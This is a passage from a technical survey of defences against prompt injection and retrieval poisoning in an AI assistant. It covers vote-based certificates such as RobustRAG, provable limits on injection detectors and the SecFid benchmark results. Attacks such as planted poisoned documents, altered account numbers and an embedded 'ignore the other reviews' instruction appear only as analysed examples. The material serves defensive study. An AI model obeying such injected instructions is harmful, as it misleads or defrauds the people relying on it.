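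Guaranteeing in advance that an attack won't change the answer requires a larger majority. If all ten documents are genuine and the vote is seven to three, an attacker can make it five to five by replacing two of the seven. An eight-to-two vote would become six to four, so the original answer would still win. Xiang and colleagues mostly study attackers who add documents, which pushes the lowest-ranked ones out of the top ten. For two added documents, their proof requires a lead of more than two votes among the eight that remain.

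Free-text answers are harder to count than votes because the same answer can be worded differently, such as "five days" and "up to five days of leave". One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and asks the model to answer again from those keywords alone. With ten answers to a short question, a keyword had to appear in at least two. A single poisoned document therefore couldn't introduce a keyword by itself, but it could provide the second appearance for one already in a genuine answer. To certify a question, Xiang and colleagues check the final answer for every combination of these borderline keywords.

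The tests used 100 questions per dataset, with ten retrieved passages and one added by the attacker. With the language model Mistral 7B, the method certified a correct answer for 71% of multiple-choice questions about the news. For news questions with short written answers, the keyword version was correct 71% of the time without an attack and 72% under two known attacks, but only 38% of answers could be certified as correct. The gap between 38% and 72% may mean that better attacks exist, or that the proof is too cautious.

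The certificate also depends on several genuine documents containing the answer. This assumption is reasonable for web searches, which Xiang and colleagues have in mind, but less so for a company's own documents. If only one document gives a supplier's account number, a single altered copy can tie the vote, or win it by replacing the original. The assumption about the number of poisoned documents can also fail. The PoisonedRAG attack plants five passages per question, and the certified accuracy falls to zero when five of ten passages are poisoned.

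*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana et al., 2025) also has the model answer from each document separately, but then uses a second model to check each pair of answers for contradictions. The system keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, and prefers higher-ranked documents to break ties. This method preserves more of the information in the documents than keywords do. If the second model makes no mistakes and fewer than half of the documents are poisoned, the system keeps exactly the genuine ones.

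If the second model is fallible, wording matters again, because an attacker can phrase a false claim so that the model misses the contradiction. Shen and colleagues' theorem for this case assumes that at most a fifth of the documents are poisoned and that the error rates are low. If $m$ documents are genuine, the probability that the model wrongly finds a contradiction between two of them must be below $1/(2m)$. This limit is 6.25% for eight genuine documents and 0.625% for 80. The theorem guarantees a high probability of success only when there are many documents, which is also when this condition is hardest to meet. The model they used was about 91% accurate on an ordinary test and 70% accurate on a deliberately difficult one. Those figures include other kinds of error, but they give little reason to think the model would meet the condition comfortably.

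The theorem also assumes that poisoned answers contradict genuine ones, but an answer that adds a supplier to a list of recommendations may not contradict anything.

### Coverage and cost

The next table compares the three approaches. Their accuracy losses come from different tasks, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Certificate | Texts covered | Main assumption | Cost in accuracy without an attack |
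|---|---|---|---|
| Box built from rewordings | Any text whose embedding is in a verified box | The rewordings used to build the box keep the correct label | About 1 percentage point |
| Smoothing over listed edits | Any text within a stated number of edits | The classifier still works on damaged copies | 24 points with 10% of the text replaced; none if only a suffix is affected |
| Counting sources | Any wording, in a limited number of documents | Enough genuine documents contain the answer | Short answers: from a 3-point gain to a 7-point loss; biographies: a loss of 1 to 15 points out of 100 |

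The boxes have little overall downside, but training on them shifts errors from missed questions to false alarms. In Casadio and colleagues' later experiment, it raised the share of robot questions caught from 91.3% to 98.9% but lowered the share of alarms that were correct from 95.7% to 85.1%. Counting sources took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as much computing time as an ordinary RAG system in Xiang and colleagues' tests.

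Only counting votes across sources covers free rewording, but it can't protect every part of the assistant. A user's prompt is a single source, so no other source can outvote it. A saved note has the same problem if no other note covers its subject. Voting protects the final answer, but not necessarily what happens before it. If the model can send emails while it reads each document, a hidden command could take effect before the votes are counted.

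A calibrated detector could help by removing poisoned documents before the vote. Suppose an attacker plants five, the detector misses each with a probability of 20%, and the vote can tolerate two. If the misses are independent, the probability that three or more get through is about 6%. But if the attacker writes all five in much the same way, their scores will be similar and they will tend to pass or fail together. If they always do, the probability rises to 20%.

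## Limits that hold for any detector

Besides certificates, researchers have proved limits on what any possible detector can do. The assumptions behind some of these limits fit the company's assistant much better than those behind others.

### The distance between attacks and clean texts

Treat attacks and clean texts as random draws from two distributions, and let TV be their total variation distance, the measure used earlier for changes in clean scores. A detector with a fixed threshold flags some set of texts $F$, so its detection rate $d$ and false-positive rate $f$ satisfy

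$$\begin{aligned}d-f&=P_{\text{attack}}(F)-P_{\text{clean}}(F)\\&\le\max_A\big|P_{\text{attack}}(A)-P_{\text{clean}}(A)\big|=\text{TV}.\end{aligned}$$

If the distance is 0.2, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% can catch at most 21% of attacks. To catch 90% at that rate, the distance must be at least 0.89. A better score or more training data can't change these limits, because the argument holds for every set $F$.

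Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, applied this inequality to detectors of AI-written text and derived a matching limit on the AUROC. At a false-positive rate of $x$, the detection rate is at most $x+\text{TV}$ and never more than 1. Averaging over all $x$ from 0 to 1, as the AUROC does, gives

$$\text{AUROC}\le\int_0^1\min(x+\text{TV},1)\,dx=\frac12+\text{TV}-\frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}.$$

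For a distance of 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. It can't be lowered in general, because Sadasivan and colleagues construct a pair of distributions and a detector that reach it.

The bound is hard to use mainly because nobody knows the distance for real text, since there are far too many possible texts to estimate the probability of each. A detector that works gives a lower limit on the distance, because $d-f$ can't exceed it. The distance may still be large when a detector fails, because a better detector may exist.

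In an experiment that illustrates this, Sadasivan and colleagues had a small model paraphrase 1,000 machine-written passages. The AUROC of one detector, DetectGPT, fell from 0.965 to 0.598, not far above chance. A trained detector from OpenAI still caught about 92% of the paraphrased passages at a false-positive rate of 1%, which implies a distance of at least 0.91. Sadasivan and colleagues suspect that the training data for trained detectors included some of the human articles in the test, so this figure may be too high for new texts.

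Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, object that a detector may have several texts from the same source. Suppose 10% of clean texts and 30% of attacks contain a web address, and the two kinds of text don't otherwise differ. The distance between them is 0.2. If each sender has submitted 100 independent texts, the operator can flag every sender who included an address in at least 18 of them. This rule flags about 1% of honest senders and more than 99% of attackers. In general, the distance between the two kinds of sender approaches 1 exponentially as the number of texts grows.

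Sadasivan and colleagues reply that texts from one source are often correlated, and that a detector may have only one text to examine. Pooling texts could help the company's assistant against a user who sends hundreds of prompts, but not against a supplier who sends a single attachment.

### What an encoder can lose

The limit is at least as tight for a detector that uses only embeddings. Any set of embeddings corresponds to a set of texts, namely those that the encoder maps into it. The largest difference in probability over sets of embeddings is therefore a maximum over only some of the possible sets of texts, and it can't exceed the maximum over all of them. If $E$ is the encoder,

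$$\text{TV}\big(E(\text{attack}),E(\text{clean})\big)\le\text{TV}(\text{attack},\text{clean}).$$

This is a case of the data-processing inequality. The inequality also applies when the detector turns the embedding into a single score, so each step can reduce the distance but not increase it.

Suppose every genuine supplier list has the right account number and every attack has a wrong one. The distance between genuine and attack texts is 1, and a detector that had the right numbers could separate them without error. If the encoder ignored digits, a genuine list and its altered copy would have the same embedding. If the attacker altered a random selection of genuine lists, the distance between the embeddings would be 0, and a detector that used only the embeddings would flag attacks exactly as often as clean lists. A better encoder would preserve more of the original distance. The operator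 could also give the detector other information, such as who sent the document, which may raise the limit and cannot lower it.

The inequality also weakens some evidence that detection gets harder as language models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues sorted a model's tokens into five groups, replaced each token by its group, and estimated the distance between human text and GPT-2's output. The distance was smaller for larger GPT-2 models. But grouping tokens discards information, as an encoder does, so the distance between the grouped texts is only a lower limit on the distance between the original texts. That limit can fall without the true distance falling. They found a similar trend in exact distances, but for short sequences in an artificial language.

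### From a detector to a classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) shows that, if computing time doesn't matter, the best detector can withstand alterations at most twice as large as those the best classifier can withstand.

The detector in this result is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust up to distance $\varepsilon$ on an input $x$ if it classifies $x$ correctly and, for every altered version within $\varepsilon$, either gives the correct label or rejects it. Tramèr uses such a detector to build a classifier that never rejects and is robust up to $\varepsilon/2$. If the detector accepts an input, the classifier uses the detector's label. Otherwise, it searches within $\varepsilon/2$ of the input for a version the detector accepts and uses that version's label.

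If an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$, the search succeeds because the original $x$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the altered input and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is at most $\varepsilon/2+\varepsilon/2=\varepsilon$ from $x$, so its label is correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. The reduction also works in reverse, turning a robust classifier into a slow detector with twice the range.

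For images, the search would take far too long. However, the classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and Tramèr argues that current classifiers are limited by data rather than computing power. A claim to detect changes of size $\varepsilon$ should therefore be about as surprising as a claim to classify correctly despite changes of size $\varepsilon/2$.

Tramèr checked 14 published image detectors in this way. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than the best one known at the time. One of these was the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues, whose results implied at least 81% accuracy under attack at a distance where the best classifier reached 59%. Most of the 12 had been tested only on fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke many of the detectors. Proved results fit the factor of two much better. One certified detector was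 accurate on 37% of images at a given distance, and a certified classifier was accurate on 39% at half that distance.

The reduction works only for distances that obey the triangle inequality, such as the number of replaced words. The search can be practical for text. Suppose a sentence has 20 words with three permitted synonyms each, and a detector is robust to any four replacements. A classifier built from this detector would be robust to two replacements and would run the detector on at most 1,771 versions of the sentence.

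"Means the same" doesn't behave like a distance, because small changes in meaning add up over several rewordings. The reduction also assumes that an attack is an altered version of an input with a correct label, but a poisoned document may be entirely new. The reduction therefore barely applies to a filter that judges documents one at a time, but it applies to an assistant that answers from ten documents if we measure distance by the number of documents replaced. If an assistant always answered correctly or declined to answer when an attacker replaced up to four documents, we could use it to build a very slow assistant that always answered correctly when the attacker replaced up to two.

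### Learning from clean examples alone

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study when a method can learn from familiar inputs to detect unfamiliar ones. Their paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extends *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). They call detection learnable for a family of problems if a single method, given enough clean examples, gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector on every problem in the family. The same number of examples must be enough to reach a given accuracy on every problem.

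Suppose two companies each receive equal numbers of attacks and clean documents, and half of the clean documents are notes and half are contracts. At the first company, the attacks look exactly like contracts, so the best rule is to flag everything that looks like a contract, which misclassifies 25% of all documents. At the second, the attacks look exactly like notes, so the best rule is to flag everything that looks like a note.

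The clean documents are the same at both companies, so a method that learns only from them must choose the same rule for both. A rule that flags contracts would misclassify 75% of the second company's documents. For any rule, the two companies' error rates add up to 100%, so at least one company has an error rate of 50% or more, however many clean documents the companies collect.

Fang and colleagues prove that detection isn't learnable for the family of all possible problems, because clean and unfamiliar inputs may overlap. This holds whether they measure success by error rate or AUROC. Detection can still be unlearnable when the two kinds of input never overlap, and for detectors built from fully connected neural networks, it is learnable in that case only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Texts of limited length meet this condition, but that doesn't help much in practice. The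 theorem is about what happens as the data grow without limit, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 1,000-token texts has about 4,700 digits.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider these results too pessimistic. They show that several become positive under non-uniform learnability, a weaker standard that lets the number of examples needed vary from case to case. The weaker standard can't help in the two-company example, because no number of clean documents is enough there.

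These limits are consistent with the conformal guarantee, which covers only false alarms. To catch attacks, a detector calibrated on clean data has to rely on some assumption about them. MEMSAD, for example, relies on poisoned notes resembling users' questions. Fang and colleagues likewise conclude that different situations need different detectors.

### Filters weaker than the model

The total variation bound applies to any detector, however slow, but a real filter usually has to run much faster than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch et al., 2025) proves a separate limit for fast filters. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there exist a language model and a source of attack prompts such that the attacks make the model produce harmful output, and no filter significantly faster than the model can tell the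 attacks from the harmless prompts. Generating the attacks takes about as much computation as generating the harmless prompts.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that are quick to create but take a set amount of computing to solve. Cryptographers have proposed several constructions, whose security depends on unproved but widely used assumptions.

The attacks in this theorem produce harmful output and the harmless prompts don't, so an operator could separate them by running the model and checking its output. The total variation distance between the two kinds of prompt is therefore close to 1, and the filter fails only because it has too little computing time to tell them apart.

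The assumption about speed fits embedding detectors, since their encoders are typically much smaller than the models they protect. The assumption about the model is harder to accept. The theorem establishes that filtering fails for some model, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the one they construct may behave in a contrived way. They argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often foreshadowed real attacks. The theorem proves that no method can produce a reliable fast filter for every possible model without access to its internals, but not that filters must fail for any model now in use. It also doesn't cover activation probes, which use the model's own computation.

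Two further theorems cover much slower filters, including any that runs in polynomial time. However, they assume that the model helps the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by having a public one. That assumption could hold for a model from a hostile developer, but probably not for one the company chose because it trusts the supplier.

### An instruction and a quotation of it

The same sentence can be an attack in one document and ordinary content in another. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a product review that tells the reader to ignore the other reviews and call the product terrible. An assistant translating the reviews should translate this sentence, but one summarising them shouldn't obey it. A detector that scores only the sentence gives it the same score in both cases, even if its encoder captures the meaning perfectly.

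Their benchmark, SecFid, measures what models do with such text. Each of its 1,168 examples contains an inserted question, chosen so that the output shows how the model treated it. In one example, the task is to list the universities in a document, and the inserted question is which state Stanford University is in. A model that executes the question answers "California". One that processes it as data adds Stanford to the list, and one that ignores it leaves Stanford out. The other tasks are counting, translation and editing.

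Hermon and colleagues define security as the share of outputs that don't execute the question, and fidelity as the share that don't ignore it. They tested 48 configurations of models and defences, and none came close to 100% on both. The next table shows some of the results. Its rows don't add up to 100% because an output can both execute and process the question, and some outputs fit no category.

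| System | Executed | Ignored | Processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 7.7% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% | 67.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 53.7% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.2% | 3.5% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign | 0.7% | 29.0% | 70.1% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 26.0% | 16.8% | 59.9% |
| GPT-5.4, most reasoning | 5.1% | 15.4% | 75.2% |

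SecAlign and DefensiveTokens both nearly eliminate the execution of inserted questions, so they would score about equally on a test that counted only successful attacks. But DefensiveTokens makes the model ignore more than half of the inserted questions. Of the questions that the undefended Llama 3.1 8B executed, the model correctly processed 54% with SecAlign and only 27% with DefensiveTokens.

The trade-off looks less severe if we count correct processing instead of fidelity. Even an output that executes the question or makes no sense counts towards fidelity if it doesn't match the "ignored" answer. So the undefended Llama 3.3 70B has the highest fidelity, 96.5%, but correctly processes only 57.1% of the questions. SecAlign raised both security and the share of questions processed correctly for both Llama models. With the most reasoning, GPT-5.4 improved on all three measures.

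Training can also reduce the loss. Hermon and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller SecAlign model to prefer processing to ignoring, and ignoring to executing. On editing, a task left out of the training, the processed share rose from 43.2% to 80.6%, and execution stayed at about 1%. All these results come from fixed questions, so they don't show how the models would perform against an attacker who adapts.

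Some passages will remain uncertain, and for these the threshold described earlier applies, which depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose a passage has a 5% chance of being an attack. If processing an attack is as harmful for a translation service as dropping a harmless passage, its threshold is 50%, so it should keep the passage. If processing an attack is 99 times as harmful for a payment assistant as dropping a harmless passage, its threshold is 1%, so it should drop the passage.

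Hermon and colleagues prove that no fixed choice is best for all costs. This follows almost immediately from how the threshold depends on costs, and an operator who knows the costs can set the threshold to match. The proof also covers only two actions, while a real system could ask the user, send the passage to a reviewer, or keep the text but prevent it from triggering any action.

### An attack also has to work

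The total variation bound is restrictive only if attacks can resemble clean texts and still work. Let $W$ be the set of texts that would achieve the attacker's aim, and let $w$ be the share of clean texts that happen to be in it. A detector that flagged exactly the texts in $W$ would catch every working attack with a false-positive rate of $w$, so

$$\text{TV}\ge1-w$$

whatever the attacker writes. The attacker can do no better than to imitate the clean texts that are in $W$, which makes the distance equal to $1-w$. If only 1% of clean texts would work as attacks, the distance is at least 0.99, and the statistical bound allows an almost perfect detector.

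How much this helps depends on what the attack needs and where the detector operates. Suppose only 3% of the company's documents are ever close enough to a staff question for the assistant to retrieve them. For a filter that checks new documents, the attack's need to be retrieved keeps $w$ at or below 3%. But if the filter runs after retrieval, the clean documents it checks have all been retrieved too, so retrieval alone doesn't separate attacks from them. Evasion also has a drawback for the attacker under gradient coupling, whose assumptions imply that a small step that lowers the alarm score also lowers the similarity to the recorded question.

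An injection has to make the model obey, and few ordinary documents do that, so $w$ should be small except in collections that quote many injected commands, such as a security team's files. Even with a small $w$, the detector has to predict which texts the model will obey, and Ball and colleagues prove that this can be too hard for a fast filter.

For an embedding detector, $w$ has to include every clean text that shares its embedding with some working attack. Very few genuine supplier lists contain a wrong account number, so $w$ is close to zero when measured on the texts. But almost every genuine list could be given a wrong account number with almost no change to its embedding, so among supplier lists $w$ is close to 100% when measured on embeddings. A detector that uses only embeddings can therefore do little better than flag lists at random.
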